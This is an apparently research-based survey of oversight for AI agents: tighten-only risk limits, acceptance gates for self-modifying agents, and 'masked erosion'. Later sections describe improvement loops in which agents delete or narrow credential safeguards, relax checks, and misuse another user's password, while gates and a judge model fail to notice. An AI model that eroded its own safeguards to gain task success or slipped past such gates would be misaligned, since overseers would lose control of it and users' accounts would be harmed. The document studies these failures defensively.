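For 20 weeks the software blocks fewer than one payment in 100, and an operator watching the block rate would see little wrong. Five weeks later it blocks half of them, and within another two days it blocks almost all of them.

Suppose a person outside the loop reviews the blocked payments every 13 weeks, finds that they were legitimate, and restores the limit to 80. The reviewer reads about 26 cases each time, and the share of payments blocked never rises much above 0.3%. With a review every four weeks, the reviewer reads only about six cases each time, and the limit never falls below about 79.4. A review every 26 weeks comes too late, because by then the software has been blocking nearly everything for several days. The interval between reviews therefore has to be short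 compared with the time the limit takes to collapse, and nobody can judge that time from the early block rate alone.

The reset works because the reviewer checks whether the blocks were right. Restoring the limit on schedule without this check would also erase the evidence from real fraud. Raising the limit above 80 because the blocks were false would bring back gradual loosening.

Many systems send suspicious actions to a person instead of blocking them, so that person gets more cases to review as the limit falls. Suppose a reviewer can clear 20 cases a week. In the simplest queueing model, the average time until a decision is 1/(20 − *a*) weeks, where *a* is the number of new cases a week. At a limit of 74, eight new cases arrive each week and a decision takes a little over half a day. With 19 new cases, it takes a week. Once the limit drops to about 70.5, more than 20 cases arrive each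 week and the queue keeps growing. Real fraud waits in the same queue as false alarms, so a stricter limit can delay the response to the cases it was meant to catch.

### A person approves the tightening too

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes Know Your Agents, open-source software that rates how risky an agent is. The software requires a person's approval before it learns from an incident, even if the lesson is to be stricter. To score an agent, it adds up weights for the agent's tools, data and working environment, increases the total for dangerous combinations, and caps the score at 100. An agent that scores 85 or more needs explicit approval.

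Each customer organization, called a tenant, may raise the platform's default weights but not set them below the default. If the default for personal data is 12, a tenant may set it to 30 but not to 10. Whether the tenant can later go back from 30 to 20 is unclear. The formal definition compares a new weight only with the default, which makes the default a fixed minimum and would allow 20. The proof takes the larger of the old and new weights, so the weight would stay at 30. That rule is a ratchet, and under it a tenant could not undo a mistaken increase.

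The platform's administrators are exempt and may lower the default itself. They can therefore reset the system from outside, but the guarantee protects a tenant only as far as the tenant can trust them.

KYA can also receive recommended weights from a central service. It checks each recommendation's digital signature and expiry date, rejects any weight below the platform default, and, unless configured otherwise, holds the rest until an operator approves them. An attacker who stole the signing key could therefore make a tenant's limits too strict, but could not push them below the default. Quadri tested the four checks with 1,200 inputs, each built to fail one of them, and the intended check stopped every input. The test confirms that the checks work as written, but not that they would withstand an inventive attacker.

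After a serious incident, KYA suggests higher weights for the factors involved but does not apply them. The code's documentation warns that automatic changes would create a feedback loop in which one false alarm "silently weakens the governance model". Under a tighten-only rule, though, a false alarm could only raise a weight, so the danger is better described as over-restriction, which might weaken safety indirectly by giving reviewers too many cases. RiskGate's Autopilot, by contrast, tightens without asking for approval. A KYA tenant can still list weights that the software may change automatically, provided the recommendations are signed and pass the other checks.

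KYA lets an individual agent's trust score recover with time, even from the range it labels "blocked". Each agent starts with a score of 50 and loses 3 points for trying to use a tool outside its permitted set, or 10 for leaking data. Twelve forbidden tool calls bring the score to 14, which is in the blocked range. Old evidence has more reason to fade from the trust score than from the weights, because the score reflects one agent's recent conduct, while the weights are rules about kinds of agents.

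Related one-way rules are already in wide use. Quadri points to Istio, which controls traffic between software services and lets a rule that denies access override one that allows it. In Google Cloud, a denial at a lower level of an organization can narrow the permissions granted above it but never widen them. These rules settle conflicts between instructions and do not tighten in response to data, so they cannot keep tightening out of control as the payment limit did. An administrator with enough authority can still delete a denial. There is less evidence about adaptive limits, and neither Marín and Chaudhary nor Quadri gives figures on who relaxes them in practice or how often.

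### Limits that relax when conditions improve

A limit does not have to be one-way to be protected from gradual loosening. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tightens a limit when conditions are about to change too fast for the agent to adapt, and relaxes it afterwards. The method forecasts how much the environment will change over the next ten updates and divides this by the largest change from which the agent reliably recovered during training. If the ratio is *ρ*, the highest permitted risk is

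*τ* = *τ*₀ − *λ* max(0, *ρ* − 1),

where *λ* sets how strongly the limit reacts. With *τ*₀ = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 in calm conditions and 0.3 when *ρ* is 2, and it returns to 0.5 when *ρ* falls back to 1.

The limit can never exceed *τ*₀, so repeated relaxation cannot keep raising it. An attacker who made the forecast look calm would get only the original limit. This removes much of the reason for a tighten-only rule, provided that *τ*₀ is safe whenever the forecast is wrong.

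The test simulated a car merging onto a highway, with ten training runs for each version. In the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, a learning agent without the method broke a safety rule in 6.9% of steps. Replacing risky actions with safer ones reduced this to 5.1%. When training also penalized risk, the rate was 4.4%, but the difference between 5.1% and 4.4% is well within the margin of error. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rate was lowest for the version that only replaced actions, at 3.1%, compared with 4.0% for the combined method and 7.0% for the agent without the method.

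These figures are little evidence of how well the agent recovers from a change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step. Each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes, which explains why the unprotected agent did equally badly in both periods. The experiment also had no version with a fixed limit, so the benefit may come from having any limit at all. It didn't include full results for driving performance, so it provides no measure of over-restriction.

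A related method, LILAC+, did face a fixed limit in a similar driving task. It adapts the limits to current and expected traffic, tightens them when the agent may adapt too slowly, and rations a total budget for unsafe behaviour. Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) gives these averages over 30 runs:

| Limits | Violations | Reward |
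|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed limits prevented 97% of the violations. The adaptive limits prevented two-thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by another 8%. They also kept slightly less clearance on average than the fixed limits, which suggests that their caution was better timed and not just stricter throughout. A comparison with a stricter fixed limit would have tested this directly.

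The budget allows the limit to rise as well as fall. In the simplest form, the cost allowed at each step is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps to go, the agent may incur a cost of 0.1. If it incurs none for 50 steps, the allowance doubles to 0.2. If it incurs 8 in that time, the allowance falls to 0.04. The total can never exceed 10, so small losses cannot accumulate without limit. But an agent that has incurred no cost could incur all 10 on the last step, so the rule would be a poor one where one large accident is worse than many small ones. The version in the experiments also reduces the allowance when dangerous traffic is expected.

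LILAC+ depends on recognizing the conditions correctly. In the experiments it read the traffic conditions from the simulator, so the results do not show how it would perform if it identified them wrongly. It also needs a safe action to be always available. RiskGate meets the same requirement by counting a stopped agent as safe, which works for software that can delay a payment but not for a car halfway through a merge.

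## Acceptance gates for agents that change their own instructions, 2025 and 2026

Limits on an agent's actions, like those in RiskGate and LILAC+, do not address what happens when the agent rewrites its own instructions. In 2025 Shao and colleagues used the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong. They found it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, including agents built on leading models. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent learns from past interactions that refunds please customers and starts to give too many.

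An agent that changes its own instructions can also lose skills. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Ratchet) tested several self-editing methods on streams of tasks whose type changed without warning. An agent using RRSI, which keeps rewriting a single set of instructions, ended up solving 67.9% of the test tasks, while the same model with no learned instructions solved 69.9%. On one stream, the agent's score on the first type of task fell by 20 percentage points after it adapted to the second. RRSI already had an acceptance gate, but the gate didn't limit how much performance could drop on any single task.

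### Replaying old sessions under a new rule

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes a stricter gate. A program called the Harness wraps an agent whose weights stay fixed, and an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. The Harness checks for a problem either when the score has gone ten turns without rising by at least 0.02 and its best value is still below 0.5, or when the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. If a second set of measurements confirms the problem, the Harness saves the session and posts a notice. The agent can then inspect the record and write a rule, such as checking the file path before any destructive action.

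The rule takes effect immediately, but only on trial. The Harness replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which at least some measurements were good. It keeps the rule if

- the measurement that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and
- no measurement falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

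The agent writes the rules but cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the saved sessions. The gate compares each new score on a saved session with the score recorded when the Harness saved it, which prevents the standard for that session from gradually loosening.

The Harness kept 420 rules and rejected 383 based on replay. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work, so a gate that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have kept them. In one case, task completion fell by 0.60.

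Some of the 211 may have been harmless, because chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent succeeds at certain tasks half the time, whatever its instructions. If the gate replays three sessions that failed, there is a 7-in-8 chance that at least one now succeeds. If it also replays two that succeeded, there is a 3-in-4 chance that at least one now fails. A rule with no effect would then appear to fix its target and damage something else about 66% of the time, and would pass the gate 22% of the time. Real scores vary less than this, and a drop of 0.60 is unlikely to be just noise. But the failed sessions are chosen for their low scores and the protected ones for their high scores, so both tend to move back towards the average when replayed. Also replaying the sessions without the new rule would show how much of the change was due to chance.

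### Two protected sessions and three new ones

The gate also misses damage, because it replays few protected sessions and doesn't choose them for their relevance to the rule. If a rule harms 10% of the things the agent used to do well, replaying two randomly chosen sessions will reveal the harm only 19% of the time. The gate would need to replay 29 sessions for a 95% chance of detecting it. The count of 211 therefore leaves out rules whose damage didn't appear in the replayed sessions, and may include some rules that did no damage.

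When the Harness can't replay a session, it uses a weaker test called a forward trial. It applies the rule in three new sessions and counts how many show the old failure. The rule passes if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. With no earlier history, the Harness sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so the rule passes if even one of the three sessions is free of the failure. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, a rule that has no effect still has an 88% chance of passing. A forward trial also has no protected sessions, so it cannot detect whether the rule damages anything else.

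This weaker test decided most cases. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the Harness kept 1,244, but replay settled only 803 of these decisions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, replay would have required rebuilding the whole task environment, so the Harness relied on forward trials and discarded no rules. On airline customer-service tasks, a mistake in the units of the replay budget ended many replays before they reached the relevant behavior.

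### Sixteen paired runs

The experimenters ran four models on four sets of tasks, each with and without the Harness, which made 16 pairs. The average task score was higher with the Harness in all 16. The gains were mostly small, and the confidence interval excluded zero in only two pairs:

| Tasks and model | Without the Harness | With it | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps), GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
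| Retail customer service, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.669 | 0.701 | 0.003 to 0.061 |

The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose in 12 pairs and stayed the same in four. If the Harness made no difference and the pairs were independent, 16 wins out of 16 would happen about once in 65,000 times. The Harness therefore probably helps, but this doesn't show that the gate does, because the Harness also gives the agent warnings when its work is going badly and tools for examining what went wrong. The experimenters didn't do any runs in which every rule was accepted immediately, which would have isolated the gate's effect, and they list this as the main missing comparison. The full system cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

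### Seventy rules that had each passed

On AppWorld, GPT-5.6-Luna with the Harness got worse relative to its paired run as it accumulated rules. It was ahead by 0.017 over the first quarter of the tasks and behind by 0.016 over the last. The average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and the amount of text the model read per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the plain agent. The rules may have contradicted each other or competed for the model's attention, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. GPT-5.6-Terra went from 10 rules to 47 on the same tasks without a clear decline.

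The Harness checks for this kind of problem by replaying every saved session with all the active rules in force. The set of rules fails if any measurement in any session has dropped by 0.05 or more. But the total decline was only 0.033, spread over many tasks, most of which were not among the saved sessions. Replay may also fail to recreate the conditions that confused the agent, such as which rules it retrieved. A cap of 50 skills, like the one in Ratchet, would have stopped the growth earlier, but no run tested whether that would have prevented the decline.

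### A ratchet on the judge

The Harness can protect only what its evaluator measures, and the evaluator makes mistakes too. During development, it marked agents down for using the Harness's own tools, and 14% of a sample of its explanations blamed those calls. Clearer guidance cut this to 0.17%. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, put an acceptance gate on the evaluator itself. (Again the first author is not the Feng who studied medical software.)

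Their system handles office work that comes with no answer key. For each task, language models write a set of checks. If the agent writes a weekly report, for example, one check might recalculate the completion rate from the original rows and find that it is 78%, not the 92% in the report. Before relying on the checks, the system attacks them with three kinds of example: work that should pass, work with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label each example without seeing the checks. When the checks disagree with a label, the system proposes a repair and accepts it only if the new checks

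- still agree with every label that the old checks agreed with,
- agree with at least one new label that the old checks got wrong, and
- leave no example undecided.

Let *Q* be the final collection of labelled examples and *G*ᵥ the set that version *v* of the checks judges in agreement with the labels. The first condition means that no example ever leaves this set, so *G*ᵥ ⊆ *G*ᵥ₊₁. The second means that each accepted repair adds at least one example. The set can never be larger than *Q*, so

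number of accepted repairs ≤ |*Q*| − |*G*₀|,

where the bars mean the number of examples. If the first version agreed with 12 labels and the collection ends with 40 examples, the system can have accepted at most 28 repairs. The argument resembles the bound on switches between controllers, where every return also used up part of a limited quantity. Here the limit rises whenever an attack adds examples, so the designer knows it in advance only if the number of attacks is limited too.

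The share of labels that the checks match can fall even when the proposition holds. If the checks match 18 of 20 labels and an attack adds ten examples, of which they match four, the number of matches rises to 22 but the share falls from 90% to 73%.

A wrong label is harder to deal with. If the labelling models mark a correct report as faulty and the checks agree, the gate would reject a repair that judged the report correctly, because the repair would lose an agreement. Feng and colleagues point this out, but they did not measure the labels' accuracy. If 5% were wrong, a collection of 40 would have an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A single example that stays undecided under every version also blocks all further repairs. The system may rebuild its checks between rounds of work without applying this gate, which can remove a wrong verdict but also discard correct ones.

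The checks stay fixed during each round, so a change in the standard cannot raise the agent's score. The system then chooses between a fresh attempt at the task and versions made with extra help. An assisted version can replace the fresh attempt only if a panel of models ranks it higher and it passes every check that the fresh attempt passes.

The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 45% to 54% on 50 office tasks and from 78.4% to 83.7% on 104 tasks from another benchmark, Claw-Eval. Always delivering the version revised with the help of the checks gave higher shares, 56% and 87.5%, but a lower average score. When the benchmark's own grader preferred one result to another, the checks reversed that order about 18% of the time on the office tasks and 19% on Claw-Eval. The checks are accurate enough to help choose between drafts, but this error rate is high given that the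 repair rule is meant to preserve their past verdicts. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the repair rule contributed.

### A recorded score that never falls

GUARD, the method that Zhang, Kang and colleagues propose at Google Cloud, also writes its own checks. A model turns each task into a checklist before the agent starts, and the score is the percentage of graded items that pass. Each round, the program drafts at least two new sets of instructions, scores them all on the same tasks, and takes the best one to the gate. The gate accepts it only if

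average(new) − average(current) > *H*,

where *H* is the sum of all the drops of more than 15 points, divided by the number of tasks. These large drops already lower the average on the left, so they count twice. If one task out of ten falls from 100 to 60, the others have to gain more than 80 points between them to make up for it, where an ordinary average would require only 40. The default settings also allow no more than one such drop. If isolated drops are the only reason a draft fails, the program may narrow the offending rule, so that it applies only under a stated condition, and test it once more.

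The no-downward-drift theorem follows quickly. *H* is never negative, so each accepted change raises the average, and each rejected change leaves it as it was. If Δₜ is the change in round *t*,

final score = first score + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≥ first score.

The theorem applies to recorded scores on a fixed set of tasks. The score on an individual task can still fall, since a loss of up to 15 points does not count as a drop. Over four accepted changes, a score could fall from 100 to 40 without adding to *H*, if the other scores rose enough.

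As with the best score in Ratchet, the recorded scores are likely to be too high, because the program doesn't rerun the current instructions when a new draft arrives. Suppose each task's score varies by 20 points from run to run and there are 18 tasks. The average then has an error of about 4.7 points, and the higher-scoring of two equally good drafts will score on average 2.7 points above its true average. If the gate accepts that draft, a later one that is truly 2 points better will usually score lower.

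A further part of the theorem allows for this error. With a single group of tasks, if *N* is the number of versions scored, *m* the number of runs behind each average and *σ* the variation of a single run, then with probability at least 1 − *α*

true final score ≥ true first score + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T − 2*σ*√(2 ln(2*N*/*α*)/*m*).

With *N* = 10, *m* = 18, *σ* = 20 and *α* = 5%, the last term is 33 points, so the recorded gains have to exceed 33 points to establish with confidence that the agent has improved. Reducing the term to 5 points would take 767 runs of every version. Zhang and colleagues present the formula as a guide to how much data is needed, and acknowledge that it provides no useful guarantee for benchmarks the size of theirs.

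Their experiments are better evidence for the gate than the theorem is. On 236 tasks from five areas of office software, the full method scored 66.5% on average and the agent without learned instructions scored 65.8%. Removing the gate lowered the average to 56.1% and made results worse in three of the five areas. This is close to the comparison that the Harness experiments lacked, and it suggests that the gate helps mostly by preventing losses. Of the 19 changes that the gate accepted after running the tasks, 15 did better than the starting agent on separate test tasks and four tied with it.

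On the streams where RRSI's performance declined, GUARD raised the average from 69.9% to 73.2%, and its average did not fall at any of the 12 measurement points. The gate rejected the proposed update at three of those points. The best rival method reached 72.4%, about three tasks in 360 fewer than GUARD.

GUARD's published score on a calendar benchmark is 80.8%, compared with 71.9% for the agent without learned instructions. But Zhang and colleagues tried five versions of GUARD on the same 43 test tasks, and the published one scored highest. This selection inflates the score, since the five versions averaged 77.1%. All five beat every rival method, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the published score suggests.

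### Tests that remain valid under constant checking

More data would reduce the noise, but checking the results after every batch with an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher applies a two-sided 5% test after each of several equal batches and stops at the first significant result, that chance is about 14% with five batches and 25% with twenty. With unlimited batches, a false alarm is eventually certain. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a gate built on tests that remain valid however often the agent checks the results.

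Such a test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes 20% of the current total on each comparison, in which the old and new versions attempt the same task. A win for the new version multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and ties don't count. If the new version is no better, it wins at most half the time, so the money isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. A gate that accepts the change at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a change that is no improvement, even if it checks after every comparison indefinitely.

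Small improvements can take a very long time to prove. With a 20% stake, a new version that wins 70% of comparisons typically needs about 50 of them to be accepted, and one that wins 60% needs about 150. A version that wins 52% is also better than the current one, but at that stake the losses outweigh the gains over time, and it has only about a one-in-six chance of ever being accepted. With a 4% stake, the gate would almost certainly accept it eventually, after about 3,700 comparisons. Sengupta's tests adjust the stake using earlier results, which avoids the worst choices, but small improvements remain hard to detect. If the two versions are equally good, there is at least a 95% chance that the money never reaches 20 units, so the gate can go on abstaining indefinitely, which protects the agent from a bad change but also stops it from improving. Like the reinforcement learning test of Thomas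 and colleagues, Sengupta's gate can report "no solution found" and keep the current version.

The gate also has to divide its error budget among all the changes the agent may ever propose. Sengupta uses a schedule that needs no limit on their number. In a simple version, the *k*th change gets a share of 6/(*π*²*k*²), and the shares add up to 1. With a total budget of 5%, a change that wins 70% of comparisons would need about 58 comparisons if it came first, 133 if it came tenth and 209 if it came hundredth. The amount of money the bets must reach grows quickly, but the bets compound, so the number of comparisons rises much more slowly than it would if a developer halved the remaining budget each time.

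The guarantees assume that a version that is no better has at most an even chance of winning the next comparison, whatever has happened so far. An agent that changes itself may break this assumption by influencing which tasks it receives or how they are judged. A high score in the betting game may then reflect easier tasks or more lenient judging. Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold in such a loop.

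In his experiments on 52 real software problems, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each. But he left out the gate for edits to the agent's instructions and tools because it took too long, so the results don't show how often that gate would accept an improvement or stop a bad change.

### Release tests written before the feature

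Some safety properties don't depend on averages, and a program can check them exactly. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this idea to Antahkarana, an open-source program for running agents. Developers write the acceptance tests for a new capability before the capability itself, so nobody can adjust the tests to suit what the code does. Every later change must also pass all the earlier tests. For properties that either hold or don't, this amounts to a non-regression rule with zero tolerance against every earlier version.

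Six fixed rules apply to every release, and two of them matter most for self-improvement. First, an agent can act only with a single-use token, which the control program issues after approving that particular action. Second, like RiskGate's Autopilot, the system may tighten its own policy but needs a person to loosen it. The system can edit only its policy rules, not the machinery used to evaluate them. The control program automatically closes any proposal that doesn't include a prediction of its effects.

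To test the first rule, Soni built a small model of the control program and had a checker go through all 291 states the model can reach. No action got through without a token. He then deliberately broke the model to make sure the checker could find faults. It found a way around the token (in four steps), a token that could be used twice (five steps), and an agent that kept acting after it had been stopped (eight steps). The same exercise would be useful for the Harness. The experimenters could plant rules they knew to be harmful and measure how many of them two protected sessions catch.

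The exhaustive check covers the model, which is much simpler than the running program. To keep the two consistent, Soni replays records of the program's actions through the model and fails the release if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million artificial records that followed the rules and rejected one that he had written to break them. In another test, the program blocked all 432 attempts to make an agent act on hidden instructions. If future attacks resemble those, their success rate is very likely below 0.7%, but an attacker who knew the system could try something different.

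The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six further releases, and Soni reports that the rules protecting actions held without change. The result is encouraging, but he wrote the program, the model and the tests himself. In a trial on real hardware, the gated loop raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%. It also rejected a version that had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

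Exhaustive checking works here because the token mechanism has few states and a precise definition of failure. An instruction such as "check the source before quoting a figure" has neither, and it can change what an agent does on any task, so a gate has to test it on a sample of tasks.

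## What acceptance gates fail to see: lost redundancy and limits of verification, 2026

A sample of tasks shows how an agent behaves with all its instructions in place, but not how it would behave if one of them stopped working. When two instructions prevent the same harm, deleting one changes almost nothing that a gate can measure. Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long call the gradual loss of such backup instructions masked erosion, and in *Masked Erosion* they tested how readily acceptance gates allow it.

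### Four safeguards, sixteen combinations

Their main test uses the simulated apps of AppWorld. The agent has notes that contain login details. In a trap task, the note for the app it needs holds another user's working password, which the task never requires. A program records harm if the agent does anything in that user's account beyond logging in. There are four safeguards:

- an owner label on each note names the person it belongs to,
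- a match check lets the agent use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own,
- an account check tells the agent to confirm, after logging in, whose account it is in, and
- a general rule forbids the use of anyone else's credentials.

The team measured harm for all 16 combinations with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and counted a combination as protected if harm occurred in at most 5% of runs. Their measure of safeguard depth, the margin, is the smallest number of removals that leaves the agent unprotected. If *h*(*T*) is the harm rate with the set of safeguards *T*, and |*T*| is the number of safeguards in it, then

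margin(*T*) = the smallest value of |*T*| − |*T*′| over all *T*′ ⊆ *T* with *h*(*T*′) > 5%.

The margin includes the removal that finally lets the harm through, so the tank with two alarms has a margin of two, although its depth, given earlier, is one.

| Safeguards kept | Runs with harm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| Owner label and match check | 0% | 2 |
| Owner label and general rule | 0% | 1 |
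| Owner label | 0% | 1 |
| Match check | 0.8% | 1 |
| General rule | 16.7% | 0 |
| Account check | 41.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

The margin depends on which safeguards an agent has, not only how many. An agent with the owner label and the match check can lose either one and stay protected. An agent with the owner label and the general rule is exposed if it loses the label. The account check looks weak partly because the program counts the check itself as a use of the wrong account. When the program doesn't count it, the full set has a margin of three, and the team's conclusions stay the same.

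A deletion is masked if the agent is protected both before and after it. On a separate set of trap tasks, masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of cases, while deletions that left the agent unprotected caused it in 42.2%. A typical batch of 40 tasks contains about four traps, so the chance that a masked deletion causes any visible harm in the batch is 1 − (1 − 0.016)⁴, or about 6%.

### Gates that judge task success

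The team ran 411 improvement loops, most of them eight rounds long, under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, the program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, and the gate compared the agent with and without that safeguard on a new batch. In the other 18, a model rewrote the text freely.

The greedy gate accepts a change if the new version solves more tasks than the old one. The paired gate applies a significance test to the tasks that only one version solves. If the new version solves five tasks that the old one failed, and still solves every task the old one did, the probability of that result by luck is 1 in 32, and the paired gate accepts the change. With four such tasks, the probability is 1 in 16, and the gate rejects it.

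In AppWorld, the greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while the paired gate accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. None of the six paired loops ended unprotected. The greedy gate was mostly responding to noise, since it would accept about 36% of edits that change nothing. Its final agents solved 35.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0% for the original agent.

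The paired gate slows this kind of erosion but doesn't stop it. The team projects a 19% chance that a paired loop will be unprotected by round 64. The gate also blocks most small improvements. If an edit truly raises task success by 7.5 points, the paired gate would accept it only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

### When a safeguard costs task success

The second environment, OpsSim, is a simulated operations service in which the agent clears old cache entries and locks. In trap tickets, the notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The most important safeguard is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting anything, but asking takes a step. When the team allowed only three steps per ticket, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none.

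Here the significance test gave much less protection. Seven of 12 paired loops with DeepSeek ended unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 greedy loops. The test worked as designed, because deleting the safeguards did raise task success.

To vary the cost, the team allowed four steps, which left the safeguards free, and then made the owner fail to answer on a chosen share of tickets. The table gives the number of paired loops, out of six, that ended unprotected:

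| Ordinary tickets lost to the safeguard | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3% | not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | not run |
| 31.7% | not run | 4 | not run |

At a cost of 15%, the smaller batches kept all six agents protected and the larger ones lost all six. To see why, let *g* be the average gain in task success from deleting the safeguard, *σ* the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on one task, and *n* the number of tasks. The average difference over the batch has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, so the gain in standard errors is

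*z* = *g*√*n*/*σ*.

The paired gate accepts the deletion with a probability of roughly Φ(*z* − 1.64), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *z* is near zero, a deletion passes only by chance. For a real gain, *z* increases with batch size. With a gain of 0.15 and no new failures, *σ* is √(0.15 × 0.85), or 0.36, so *z* is 1.9 for 20 tasks and 2.7 for 40.

With batches this small, the exact test is stricter than the formula because it requires at least five tasks that only the new version solves. A 20-task batch contains three such tasks on average and has a 17% chance of containing five or more, while a 40-task batch contains six on average and has a 74% chance. Before the runs, the team's simulator predicted that protection would usually fail when the potential gain was about four tasks per batch, which is about 20% of a 20-task batch, 9% of a 40-task batch and 3% of a 120-task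 batch.

The evidence for the direction of this effect is good, but the exact numbers are less certain. The simulator predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would fail, so the perfect result involved some luck. The 120-task batches drew repeatedly from only 60 ordinary tickets. If each ticket were counted only once, four of the ten deletions the gate accepted would have failed the test.

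*PACE* (2026), which proposes an anytime-valid test like Sengupta's, warns that a larger evaluation set only postpones false acceptances. When a safeguard lowers performance, a larger set makes its loss more likely, and the acceptance isn't false because removing the safeguard does improve performance. *Masked Erosion* simulated a test of the kind *PACE* recommends. Over 200 rounds in AppWorld, the test reduced the chance of ending unprotected from 79% to 12%, but in three-step OpsSim the reduction was only from 84% to 80%.

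### Harm audits and a change of model

A gate can also test for harm directly. In the table, the trap veto adds a condition to the greedy gate: it rejects a change that causes new harm in any trap task in the batch. The large audit runs each new version 120 times on trap tasks. The remove-one test checks that the agent stays protected when each safeguard is removed in turn. Each gate had six AppWorld loops, all run with DeepSeek. The last column gives the share of trap runs with harm after the team moved the final harnesses to a smaller model, Qwen3-30B.

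| Gate | Loops ending unprotected | Average final margin | Harm with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Trap veto | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large audit | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Remove-one test | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The large audit kept every agent protected, but in five of its six final harnesses, one more deletion could have led to harm. In a variant of OpsSim where only one safeguard blocked each kind of trap, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted. The audit therefore works when losing a safeguard causes immediate harm, but it does not preserve backup safeguards.

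In one loop, three deletions in a row passed the trap veto without any new harm, leaving the match check as the only safeguard. With that harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of runs and Qwen3-30B in 57.5%. With all four safeguards, Qwen3-30B misused them in none of 40 runs. Qwen3-30B depends mainly on the owner label, which DeepSeek can do without. Across the final harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the label and at least one other safeguard remained, and in 89 of 200 runs without the label.

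Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can do the tasks, misused credentials in at most 5% of runs with the same one-safeguard harness. The team also assumes that the operator reuses the harness with a new model without auditing it again, for example after a provider's update. The experiments don't measure how often operators do this. Even a short audit with the new model would have revealed a harm rate of 57.5%.

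Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, describe the opposite gap. Safety frameworks schedule new assessments around model training, so nobody examines changes made to the harness between assessments. They argue that a frozen model guarantees only that improvement eventually levels off, and that little can be inferred from it about how the agent behaves before then. They propose an experiment that holds the model fixed and varies only the harness, but have not run it.

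### Rules kept word for word

In the 18 loops with free rewriting, the model rarely deleted a whole safeguard and instead narrowed the checks. One new version of the account check applied only when the agent was unsure who owned a note, so it would not help an agent that was confidently wrong. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, and seven of them relaxed a check. The ten edits still raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average.

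The team then ran GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, three times with task success as its only score. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored password. With Qwen3-30B, these two misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. Seven events are too few for a reliable rate, but they show a weakness in the margin, which counts missing safeguards but not new instructions that work against them.

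A language model used as a judge found every safeguard intact in both harnesses. It flagged 17 of GEPA's other rewrites as weakening a check, but 13 of these had replaced the check with a stricter one, and only two had actually loosened it. A gate that relied on this judge would have blocked mostly safer rules and passed the change that caused the damage.

### Freezing the text or removing one safeguard at a time

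The simplest remedy is to freeze the safety text so that the optimizer cannot edit it. In four free-rewriting loops with frozen text, the final agents solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In one loop, though, the model had added a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six agents protected but lowered task success by 5 points. Freezing a single rule works only if the designer already knows which rule matters most.

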